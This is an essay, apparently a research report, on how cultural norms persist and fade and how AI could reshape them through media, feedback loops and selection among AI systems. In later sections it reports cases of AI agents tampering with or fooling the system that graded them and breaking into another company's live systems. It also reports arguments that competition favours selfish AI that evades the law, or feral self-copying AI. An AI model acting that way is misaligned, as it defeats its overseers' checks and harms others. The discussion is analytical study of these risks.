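The shifts in everyday norms are evidence against random drift in separate societies, because chance would not make people stricter about flirting in most of 22 societies and more relaxed about crying in all of them. A single world culture could still drift randomly as a whole. The growing gap between countries is evidence against the simplest version of the view that values follow living conditions, but it fits a version in which security pushes values in a common direction while religion and history affect how far they move.

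There is less evidence about whether values shift back when living conditions worsen. Inglehart reported that several formerly communist countries moved back towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed around 1990, as his theory predicts. But their governments and official ideology collapsed at the same time, and people who had hidden their faith could now admit it. Ruck and colleagues also found that where secularisation reversed, it tended to do so shortly before income fell, which is the wrong order if hardship was the cause.

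If values follow living conditions, a society that had come to depend on machines and then lost them would start to recover thrift and discipline as its children grew up in hardship. If those norms had instead disappeared through random drift, people would have to rediscover them or learn them from someone who had kept them.

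## How fast norms change once their function is gone

Some norms have outlived the conditions that produced them by centuries, while others have faded within a lifetime. One way to compare them is by half-life, the number of generations a norm takes to lose half its strength.

### A half-life for norms

Suppose that people in the hills marry off their daughters younger than people in the valley, that the reason for the difference has disappeared, and that a share s of the gap survives from each generation to the next. The gap's half-life in generations is then

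ln(0.5) / ln(s).

If 80 percent survives each time, 64 percent is left after two generations and 51 percent after three.

| Share of the gap that survives each generation | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.7 | 17 |
| 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 78 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 164 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 338 |

Most research on persistence measures gaps between groups, and a gap can last even while the norm collapses. If people in one town went to church on 40 Sundays a year and people in another went on 20, and their grandchildren go on 21 and 1 respectively, the gap is still 20 Sundays. Abundance might reach every group at once, so the level of a norm would matter more than the gap between groups.

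The share of people who hold a value can fall quickly. The share of Australians who prize obedience in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in about forty years, which implies a half-life of roughly a generation and a half. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell more slowly between 1988 and 2019, at a pace that would halve it in 76 years, or about three generations. It isn't clear that either value had lost its function, though both declined in countries that were already rich.

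### Norms that lasted for centuries

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup traced some modern ideas about women's work to the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, is harder to combine with minding small children, and reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. Men in plough societies therefore worked the fields while women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural.

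Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They matched records of 1,265 ethnic groups to a world map of languages to estimate how many people in each country had ancestors who used the plough. After allowing for income and several features of the ancestral societies, they found that the share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 was 12.4 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in countries where nobody did. The world average was 51 percent.

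Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to take up the plough. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. When they used only the plough use predicted by local growing conditions, the gap widened to 21.6 points. That estimate is sound only if those conditions affected women's work solely through the plough.

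Beliefs might not explain the whole gap, since plough societies may also have laws and job markets that keep women at home. So Alesina and colleagues studied American-born daughters of immigrants, who all face American laws and employers. Those with plough ancestry were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, which is 35 to 50 percent of the gap between countries. Among children of immigrants in Europe, the link between plough ancestry and the belief that men have more right to scarce jobs was 36 to 49 percent as strong as in a worldwide survey.

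One generation is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of how long the norm takes to halve. If laws and job markets caused the other half of the gap, the beliefs may hardly have faded at all. Among married daughters of immigrants, the gap was 9.4 to 13.6 points, about as large as the gap between countries.

Honour culture in the American South is another well-known norm that outlasted its function. It requires men to answer insults and threats with violence, which makes sense for herders who can't rely on a sheriff to recover stolen animals. Between 1717 and 1775, more than 200,000 Scots-Irish moved to America. They were Protestants from Ulster, and many of their families had come from the lawless border between England and Scotland. In *A History of Violence*, Grosjean (2014) compared the Scots-Irish share of the population in 147 counties in 1790 with the same counties' homicide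 rates between 2000 and 2007.

In the Deep South, each extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with 25 percent more homicides by white offenders, or 18 percent more when Grosjean compared counties within the same state. She found no such link in the North, although the Scots-Irish there seem to have been just as violent around 1800.

The strength of local institutions seems to explain the difference. Grosjean measured it by how early a county was founded and how many newspapers it had per person. She estimated that in the newest county, with the fewest newspapers, an extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers would be associated with 80 percent more homicides by white offenders. In the oldest county, with the most newspapers, the link would disappear or reverse. Weak institutions did not predict violence where few Scots-Irish had settled.

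So honour culture mostly lasted where it still had a use. It has also been fading as Southern institutions have caught up with Northern ones. Grosjean reports that the settlers' influence on homicide was much greater in the early twentieth century and has fallen steadily since the early 1980s. If less than an eighth of the original effect remained in the North by 2000, its half-life there was under three generations. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because only about 40 of the counties were in the Deep South.

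German antisemitism is a better example of a norm that lasted without bringing its holders any obvious benefit. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish residents both then and in the 1920s. In 72 percent of them, people had attacked Jews during the plague.

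German towns that had a medieval pogrom were still more hostile to Jews nearly six centuries later. In the 1920s, 8.2 percent of them had a pogrom, compared with 1.1 percent of other towns. In 1928 the Nazi Party won 4.0 percent of the vote in towns with a medieval pogrom and 2.7 percent elsewhere. A difference in pogroms also appeared between neighbouring towns, typically about 20 miles apart. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so for generations many people inherited a hatred of Jews without having any Jewish neighbours. Passion plays, church carvings and local festivals may have helped keep it alive. In the Bavarian town of Deggendorf, people celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968.

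The correlation between pogroms in the two periods was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the link weakened at a steady rate over 23 generations, about 93 percent of it survived each generation, giving it a half-life of nine generations, or 225 years. The hatred may have lasted longer, because pogroms are a crude measure of how people felt. If the correlation between pogroms and underlying hostility was only 0.5 in each period, the half-life of that hostility would be about 41 generations.

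The link may also be weaker than it looks. Only one of the 88 towns without a medieval pogrom had one in the 1920s. If two more had, the difference between the two groups of towns would have fallen from about seven times to less than two and a half. Researchers are also more likely to write about hatreds that lasted than about those that vanished, so famous cases exaggerate how long norms usually persist.

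### What makes some norms fade faster

Norms seem to persist less where people have more contact with outsiders. Voigtländer and Voth found that antisemitism persisted less in the northern ports of the Hanseatic League, in southern trading cities and in cities that grew rapidly after 1750. Newcomers brought other views, and merchants who mistreated outsiders could lose business. Geographical isolation had no direct effect, so remoteness apparently mattered less than having few dealings with strangers.

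Immigrants' descendants have more contact with another culture than almost anyone. In *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019) compared the values of successive generations of immigrant families in the United States. In an earlier version covering European immigrants, they found that deep religious values, political orientation and some family and moral values moved very slowly towards the American norm. Attitudes to cooperation, effort, redistribution, premarital sex and children's independence moved faster. So did the frequency of religious practice, which suggests families stop attending services well before they stop believing.

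Giavazzi and colleagues also found that the later generations kept less of their ancestors' culture than studies of immigrants' children had implied, and they conclude that culture is less persistent than researchers had thought. This is a useful check on the plough study, which followed families only as far as immigrants' children.

The attitudes that changed faster among immigrants' descendants include those toward effort and cooperation, which are among the attitudes abundance would strain most. But these descendants live among people who already hold a different norm and may reward them for adopting it. Under abundance, people losing their work ethic might have no such example to follow, so their attitudes could change more slowly or in several directions.

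The estimates so far are easier to compare side by side.

| Norm or value | Gap or level | Rough half-life in generations | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women belong at home, among daughters of immigrants | Gap | 1 or more | Laws and job markets may explain the part that disappeared |
| Obedience in children, Australia | Level | 1.5 | People could choose only a few qualities from a list |
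| Describing oneself as religious, United States | Level | 3 | The figures cover only 31 years |
| Violence in defence of honour, northern United States | Gap | Under 3 | Nobody measured the original effect in the same way |
| Hostility to Jews, German towns | Gap | 9 or more | Pogroms are a crude measure of hostility |

In theory, a people whose surroundings keep changing should value tradition less, because inherited customs are more likely to be out of date. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested this in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* by measuring how much the climate varied from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. Populations whose ancestors lived through more variation now value tradition less, and their culture has persisted less. According to Nunn, the pattern holds among descendants of immigrants to the United States and among Indigenous peoples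 in the United States and Canada.

This could mean that rapid change caused by AI would weaken tradition, but abundance could also strengthen tradition by lowering the stakes of people's choices. The model behind the study, which has the same mix of checkers and copiers as in Nunn's chapter, allows for both. Suppose that the right action brings 10 units of benefit, finding it uses up 3, and conditions change with a probability of 10 percent per generation. About 74 percent of people then follow tradition. Doubling the chance of change reduces that share to 42 percent, because old customs become less reliable. But if abundance also halved what people gain or lose by their choice, the share would rise to 83 percent, because people would have less reason to look for the right action.

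### Do adults change, or do new generations replace them?

A norm can fade because adults drop it or because young people never take it up. The second process is slow. Suppose that people settle their values by the age of 20 and live to 80, and that there are equally many people of every age. If every adult held a norm today and no young person took it up from now on, half of all adults would still hold it after 30 years. The decline would take far longer if young people were only slightly less likely to take it up than their parents had been.

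The evidence suggests that norms change both as new generations replace old ones and as people change during their lives. Grosjean finds that older Southerners of Scots-Irish descent hold more strongly to honour than younger ones do. This fits slow generational change, though people might also grow more attached to honour as they age. But German workers' trust in others rose or fell within five years of a change of industry, and Halla and colleagues found that attitudes to claiming benefits shifted over about a decade with no clear difference between generations.

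Adults probably change their norms fastest when their daily interactions change, such as when they join a new workplace. Beliefs that people learned from their parents and seldom have to test, such as deep religious values, seem more likely to change only with a new generation. Surveying the same people for decades is the best way to distinguish change within people's lives from change between generations, because a difference between old and young people at a single date could reflect either age or upbringing.

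Norms should be able to change much faster than genes, which change only over generations. Family size lets us compare the two rates on a single trait. Collins and Page's assumptions imply that genetic selection would raise fertility by 0.3 children per woman in a 30-year generation. Brazilian fertility fell by 4 children per woman between 1960 and 2000, which is ten times as fast and in the opposite direction.

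That comparison sets a projection against one of the fastest cultural changes on record, so ten is not a typical ratio. Measured rates also depend on the length of the study. Tastes in beards can change every decade and end the century where they began, so a ten-year study would show rapid change and a hundred-year study almost none. Rates measured over one lifetime and over a thousand years can therefore differ even if both are accurate.

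### How AI could slow change

Longer lives would slow the replacement of one generation by the next. If AI-assisted medicine let everyone now alive reach 150, the young in the example above would take 60 years instead of 30 to match their elders in number. Low birth rates would delay this further. At the recent American rate of 1.6 children per woman, with mothers aged about 30, it would take nearly 90 years. At Singapore's rate of 0.87, the young would never match their elders in number while those elders lived, because each new generation would be so much smaller than the last.

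AI could also help parents shield their children from outside influences. Strict religious families who try this today have to vet books, films and friends, and often make do with duller substitutes. An AI tutor could teach mathematics well and leave out evolution. AI could also write gripping novels in which every hero shares the family's faith. It could monitor the children's messages and warn the parents at the first sign of doubt.

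Isolation would also become easier. Children from closed communities can struggle to find work among outsiders, which gives parents a reason to allow some contact with the outside world. If nobody needed a job, that reason would disappear. Trade seems to have weakened antisemitism in German cities partly because merchants depended on dealing with strangers, and people supplied by machines would not have to. If the founders of a closed community also lived for centuries, there might be no new leaders to loosen its rules.

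Closed communities seem less likely to open up than some people expect. Optimists assume that anyone who thought carefully would want true beliefs more than inherited ones, but many people care more about their faith than about what they would believe if they knew more. If one AI system told them they were mistaken, they could switch to another that agreed with them.

Sealing off a community might be harder than it sounds. Parents disagree, teenagers resent surveillance, and governments or AI companies could insist that children hear other views. A closed community could also change from within, for instance if its members competed to be the most devout. After three hundred years, its norms might be much stricter than its founders wanted, even if no outside ideas had reached it.

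### How AI could speed change up

The same tools could make the culture outside these communities change faster. Talented writers and film-makers are scarce, which limits how many movements can hold people's attention. With AI, any movement could produce skilful films and songs, test thousands of versions and keep whichever won the most followers. (How well AI systems can change opinions is a separate question.)

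When norms are copied more often, even small changes in each round add up. If people revised their values once a year and kept 98 percent of a norm each time, about 60 percent would remain after a 25-year generation, and half after about 34 years. If adults took their cues from constantly changing media, norms could change within a single generation.

Drugs or brain implants might one day let people alter their own desires. A man who disliked his ambition could remove it in an afternoon, without having to persuade anyone or raise children differently. But he could also use the same technology to fix his values permanently, so it might speed up or stop change, depending on what people wanted.

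The norms of digital minds (minds that run as software) could change fastest of all. If a community of them thought 100 times as fast as humans, it could go through 225 years of experience in a little over two years, and even a norm as persistent as the hostility in German towns could halve in that time. This would be a change in human values only if the minds were copies of people or if people adopted the minds' values. The technology is also much more speculative than better tutors or films.

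### A rough estimate

Without longer lives, altered minds or digital people, a norm that takes daily effort and has lost its material reward would probably lose half its strength in one to three generations, or about 25 to 75 years. The expectation of working long hours is an example. This estimate is based on the declines in obedience and religious identity, the fading of honour culture in the North, and the fairly quick change in immigrant families' attitudes to effort. None of these is a clean test, because other things changed too in each case.

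Norms that people tie to their faith or group could take much longer to change, perhaps five to ten generations or more. That estimate relies heavily on one study of German towns, though the slow change in immigrants' religious values also suggests a long timescale.

AI makes both the fastest and slowest rates of change less certain. If adults quickly adopted new norms from AI-made media, an effortful norm might lose half its strength in ten or fifteen years, about as quickly as attitudes to claiming benefits seem to respond to changes in welfare spending. In closed communities whose members live very long lives, norms might barely weaken for centuries. The most likely result may be a wider spread of rates, with most people's norms changing faster than before and those of a few groups hardly changing.

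In each case, the time runs from when a norm loses its function, which could be long after the first AI system can do most human work. The decline might also be very uneven. Where conformity is strong, a norm can last for decades while private support for it fades, then collapse in a few years. Giavazzi and colleagues note that changes in technology, the economy or political institutions can shift attitudes within a few years as well as over generations.

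Changes in norms would often appear first among the young. If a norm stopped passing to new generations, a survey of twenty-year-olds could show this at once, about 30 years before half of all adults lacked the norm.

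## AI systems as a new source of selection on norms

AI systems might select for or against norms that no longer help people to prosper, whereas estimates of how fast norms fade assume that nothing does. AI systems already write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, so a norm could spread because machines pass it on easily or because it keeps people using a product, regardless of whether it helps those who follow it.

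### Ideas that can outlive their believers

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this limited how harmful a culture could become, because communities whose customs badly harmed their own members tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the customs tended to disappear with them. The paper accepts that the limit was loose, since many harmful practices lasted by offering people something in return. But if AI systems can write an ideology's books, recommend them to strangers and answer the strangers' questions, the ideology no longer depends on the survival of the people it harms.

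Suppose that each follower of a self-destructive sect wins 0.08 converts a year while nearly everyone is still an outsider, and that a tenth of its followers leave or die each year. The sect dies out. If AI systems also convert 1 percent of outsiders each year, the sect's share of the population, p, settles where gains equal losses:

0.01(1 − p) + 0.08p(1 − p) = 0.1p.

The solution is about 21 percent. The sect lasts indefinitely, although its followers alone could never keep it going.

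The old limit was probably weaker than this argument suggests. Group extinction was slow even among New Guinea's warring clans, so it could quickly remove only the most ruinous norms. Abundance would also loosen the limit even if people still wrote every book, because machines would feed communities whose norms would once have starved them. A norm also still needs people to follow it, and they can refuse even when AI does the recruiting.

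### Different winners, or the same winners sooner

Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI will change which ideas win and that it will speed up competition among ideas, though either could be true without the other.

They expect AI to favour ideas that AI systems can easily process and pass on, or that benefit those systems. Their one example is Sydney, an emotional, defensive and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

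Sydney is weak evidence for the claim because humans both spread the character and contained it. People shared the conversations because they were funny and alarming, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing. The case supports the claim only in that AI systems made the character unusually easy to reproduce.

Faster copying could do harm even if people's tastes still decided which ideas spread. Suppose the odds that a person believes a slogan rise by 2 percent with each round of copying. The slogan needs about 232 rounds to go from 1 percent of the population to half, which takes more than two centuries at one round a year but less than five years at one a week. The slower pace gives people generations to notice any harm and learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned resistance "cultural antibodies" and point out how long people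 took to grow wary of spam and addictive social media.

AI could also speed up the resistance, for instance by helping people check a conspiracy theory within minutes of hearing it. Kulveit and colleagues have no data on whether attack or defence would gain more.

### Machine culture and memetic capture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues set out the broader idea of "machine culture" in 2023. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, builds on that idea and describes AI as taking part in all three stages of cultural evolution. AI produces new variants, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts found almost alien. It passes variants on, as when an assistant explains something to a user. It also selects among them, as when a recommendation system determines which video a teenager sees next. People select among machines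 too, for example when developers train a model on human ratings of its answers.

Experimental evidence supports part of this. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes 30 laboratory populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, the first generation included three machines. The machines could change how people solved problems generations later if they found strategies that people rarely discovered but could easily learn. This result concerns puzzles with better and worse answers, which few norms resemble.

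*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the argument further. The title refers to a process in which AI gradually displaces people from making, choosing, passing on and disputing their culture, until the culture no longer serves them and they can't tell. AI can displace people as authors, as the editors who decide what others see, and as the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think. Sahoo considers this more dangerous than losing jobs or votes. People judge their culture by values it gave them, so they may not notice a shift in those values as they would notice losing a job.

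This is an argument without new data, and its main example is again Sydney. Sahoo also treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the research is less settled. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite experiments that found echo chambers and others that did not, and note that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

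The claim that people can't notice capture is also hard to test, since their contentment could count as evidence for it. Sahoo's proposed index would help by tracking the share of popular culture created mainly by people, who decides what gets distributed, how much people talk to one another instead of to AI, and how varied AI output is. A falling score would show that people had less influence over their culture, even if they still endorsed the result.

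However, measurement may not make forecasting easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that the models researchers use to study a culture are increasingly the ones changing it.

### Are people starting to sound alike?

The best evidence that AI changes human habits concerns words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) examines unscripted conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes. It uses speech because a writer may paste in a chatbot's phrases, while someone chatting on a podcast has to produce her own. It compares each word that ChatGPT overuses with a blend of other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

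Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44 percent higher than this comparison predicted. The excess was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, while the share in sports podcasts fell slightly. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though only 13 of those increases were statistically clear.

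Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup." After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up one another's words to a similar degree, but a single model can now have this effect on millions of people at once.

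The influence can also reverse. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen 15 percent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30 percent below it in business ones. People may have dropped the word because they recognised it as a sign of AI writing. But OpenAI's newer models also used it less, and the two changes came too close together for the data to separate them (Han 2026, *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*). Other words that AI models favour, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common.

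A word can spread without making people more alike. Han notes that convergence requires the alternatives to become less common, and Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words ChatGPT avoids. Han also describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that gives stronger evidence of sameness. People with access to AI's ideas produced creative writing that was better by some measures but more similar to other participants' work, though even that wouldn't show that they had begun to think alike.

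Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what might happen over longer periods. Suppose that two writers naturally choose a formal phrase 20 and 60 percent of the time, while a shared AI model chooses it 50 percent of the time. If each writer moves halfway towards the model, they settle at 35 and 55 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If developers keep retraining the model on what the two write, the model moves to their average of 40 percent. The writers then settle at 30 and 50 percent, so retraining changes the style they move towards but leaves the gap at 20 points.

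Personalised models can preserve much more variety, because each one learns partly from its own user. With a shared model, people may conform more than is good for them collectively. A writer gains by sounding fluent and clear, but has little reason to consider what readers lose when everybody sounds the same. (Some sameness is useful, since shared conventions make writing easier to follow.)

### From words to opinions

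Borrowing a word is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about religion or work. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI writing assistants, search tools and chatbots influenced people's opinions. In some, AI also reduced the variety of opinions or strengthened people's existing biases, though many of the tasks were artificial, such as sorting images into two categories. They caution that influence on opinion isn't necessarily harmful or irreversible.

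How long an AI system's influence lasts matters as much for norms as its initial size. Suppose a monthly conversation with the system always moves a person 5 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale. If half the accumulated shift fades before the next conversation, she never ends up more than 10 points from where she started. If only a tenth fades, she could eventually move almost 50 points. An experiment that measures opinions just after one conversation can't distinguish these cases. The word experiment has the same weakness, since it covered a single session.

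Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that feedback between people and AI will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. In this loop, a user tells a chatbot what she thinks, and developers train the next model on conversations like hers. She then treats that model's answer as an independent opinion, although it partly reflects her own.

In their model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. The AI system gives each user's view a weight of λ₁, each user gives the AI system's view a weight of λ₂, and a weight of 1 means trusting another's view as much as one's own. The group locks in a false answer if

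(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, both weights only have to exceed 0.1 for early errors to become permanent. If both are 0.12, the loop increases confidence by about 20 percent a round, and this growth compounds. New observations arrive at a steady rate, which is too slow to correct the errors. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer.

People and machines tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so the condition is less certain to hold with millions of users than it looks. If the weights that the AI system gives its users always add up to 1, lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, which means people would have to trust AI more than their own judgment. Some people might already do so on medical questions, but fewer would on how to raise a child.

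Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority's only information was what the group believed. On every topic, views ended up clustered near one extreme. But a language model played all the people, and these simulated people may defer to an authority more readily than real people do.

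Their real-world evidence, from a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, is mixed. In messages about morality, politics and religion, the variety of concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version. The hypothesis predicts this if newer models learned from people whom older ones had influenced. Among the heaviest users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

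People might also ask a new version different questions for simpler reasons, such as its being better at certain tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence. The findings are reason to test for a feedback loop, but they don't establish that one is narrowing people's values.

### Competition among AI systems

Competition among AI systems could bring back strong selection on norms. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that digital minds would face much stronger selection than people in rich countries do. They could multiply faster than their economy grew, so their wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it. Groups with bad norms could then fail, as peasant communities once did. He is less certain that digital cultures would be more varied than ours, and he sees no reason to expect internal causes to change their norms less than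 they change ours.

One of Hanson's readers objects that a virtual world could easily prevent disease, but poverty alone might be enough for his argument. More importantly, the selection would favour norms that help digital minds earn a living, such as diligence, which could be quite different from norms that are good for humans. Human norms would change only if people adopted the digital minds' norms, or if the minds were themselves copies of people.

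Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to produce selfish AI systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He argues that companies and armies will have to adopt whatever works best, so selection will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do. For example, an AI system ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The second may therefore bring in more business, and other companies will copy it. He adds that selection tends to produce selfishness except in special conditions, which he doesn't expect to hold between AI and humans.

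Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody guides it. Breeders made many dog breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. People can do the same with AI systems as long as they decide which ones to copy and which to scrap. Developers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals, which makes the process even less like blind evolution.

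But breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could deliberately select the most lethal AI. The same applies to culture, since users who keep choosing AI companions that flatter them are selecting for flattery. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

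People can also misjudge what they are selecting for. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers who kept the highest-scoring agents from such a test might be selecting for skill at cheating.

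Lo and Zhao model when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping uses resources that a system could have used to spread, and if everyone benefits from the help, so do the system's rivals. Selection therefore favours helpfulness only if it gives the helper some advantage of its own. In their model, helpfulness works as insurance. Copies of an AI system share the same weaknesses, so a single fault can disable them all, and people may then choose to restore the systems that were useful.

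Suppose in four years out of five, selfish copies double while helpful ones grow by half. In the fifth year the whole line fails, and people restore all the helpful copies but only a tenth of the selfish ones. Over the long run, an entirely selfish line grows by about 10 percent a year and an entirely helpful one by 38 percent. A line with 71 percent helpful copies does best, growing by 40 percent. But if half the selfish copies could recover without human help, an entirely selfish line would do best.

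Domestication works only while AI systems depend on people and people reward the helpful ones. Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to be fragile. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people can benefit from others' checking without doing any themselves. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to thrive.

### Can groups protect human skills?

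Selection may also act on how people use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann et al., 2026) distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves, from those who use it as a substitute and let it do most of the work. The paper extends Henrich's model, in which learners copy the most skilled person. In the extended model, either use of AI brings the average learner closer to that person but makes learners more alike, so fewer surpass the person they copied. Both effects are stronger when people use AI as a substitute.

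The table applies Henrich's equation to 1,000 people, with a typical copying error (α) seven times the spread of results (β). As in one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, complementary use of AI cuts the error by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while substitution halves both. The table's figures are multiples of the original β.

| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls short of the best person | Rise in skill per generation if everyone does this |
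|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Complement | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Substitute | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Someone who compares her neighbours' performance will use AI as a substitute rather than a complement, because substitute users perform best at any given time. But if everyone does this, skill rises more slowly than it would without AI. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, populations using AI as a complement overtook those using it as a substitute after 18 generations of learning.

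Dividing people into groups can change the result. If people mostly copy members of their own group, substitution takes longer to reach a group that uses AI as a complement. That group has time to pull ahead, and others begin to copy it. In one simulation this happened when 85 percent of encounters were within groups, but in a wider set of runs it usually required more than 90 percent.

This protection would be hard to count on under abundance. Hanson thinks the world has already lost most of its separate cultures. People may also have little reason to copy a more skilled group if skill no longer makes anyone better off. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested Henrich's model directly. Still, the result suggests that a profession or a school could preserve a skill by setting its own rules for using AI, even if individuals elsewhere gave it up.

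### What the new selectors favour

AI's clearest measured effect is to make people more alike, mostly in wording and style. The evidence that values are converging is much weaker, and people sometimes reject a habit once they associate it with AI. Personalised systems would also reduce the pressure to be alike.

Engagement, or how much people use a product, seems likely to have more influence on norms. One version of an AI companion might encourage a lonely man to accept a dinner invitation, while another keeps him talking all evening. If the company keeps whichever version people use for longer, the second will spread, and so will the idea that friends are more trouble than they are worth, even if nobody intends this. Kulveit and colleagues expect effects of this kind but don't measure them, so the argument that engagement shapes norms rests mainly on companies' incentives. Engagement can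 also spread norms that people later welcome, as Globo's soap operas may have done with women's independence.

Selection will favour human interests where people can see what an AI system does for them and can easily switch to another. An AI tutor whose pupils learn nothing should lose them within a year. An AI companion that slowly leaves a user without friends might keep him for life, because the harm comes late and he may not know what caused it. Most norms that abundance would release from material pressure also have late and scattered effects, so users' choices alone would probably protect those norms poorly.

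Sameness and engagement can also conflict, since a system that holds people's attention by adapting to each of them is less likely to make them alike. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. People might then use more of the same phrases while each becomes more fixed in the values they started with.

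## Can AI be aligned to people whose values are changing?

AI companies mostly train their systems as if people's wants stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and her later wishes.

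Alignment is harder when an AI can influence the values it is meant to serve. Suppose developers trained Alice's AI assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She would go on eating badly and be truly content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. If norms drift under abundance and AI systems contribute to that drift, the same could happen to a whole society.

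### Whose wishes, and at what time

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests, and their values. When values change, it matters most whether the target is what people want now, what they would want on reflection, or principles and procedures they accept.

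People's present wishes are the easiest to observe, but an AI that follows them will change its behaviour as they drift. If people stopped caring whether their news was true, the AI would stop checking it for them.

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. Other cases take more extrapolation. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred but also hope to become someone who hates nobody, and that person would be appalled by the plan.

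An AI aligned to what people would conclude after long thought should resist shallow drift, since a fad ought not to alter those conclusions. But the system has to start from some group's wishes. Whose wishes it extrapolates makes no difference if people born in 2000 and people born in 2200 would reach the same conclusions, but otherwise the starting date matters as much as the method. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to include how people would influence one another as they matured. The system would therefore have to predict cultural change, in which a small difference in a shared preference can decide whether a norm lasts or collapses.

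Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the system should leave options open where the future is too unpredictable, and stop safely if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a weak reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecake that exists.

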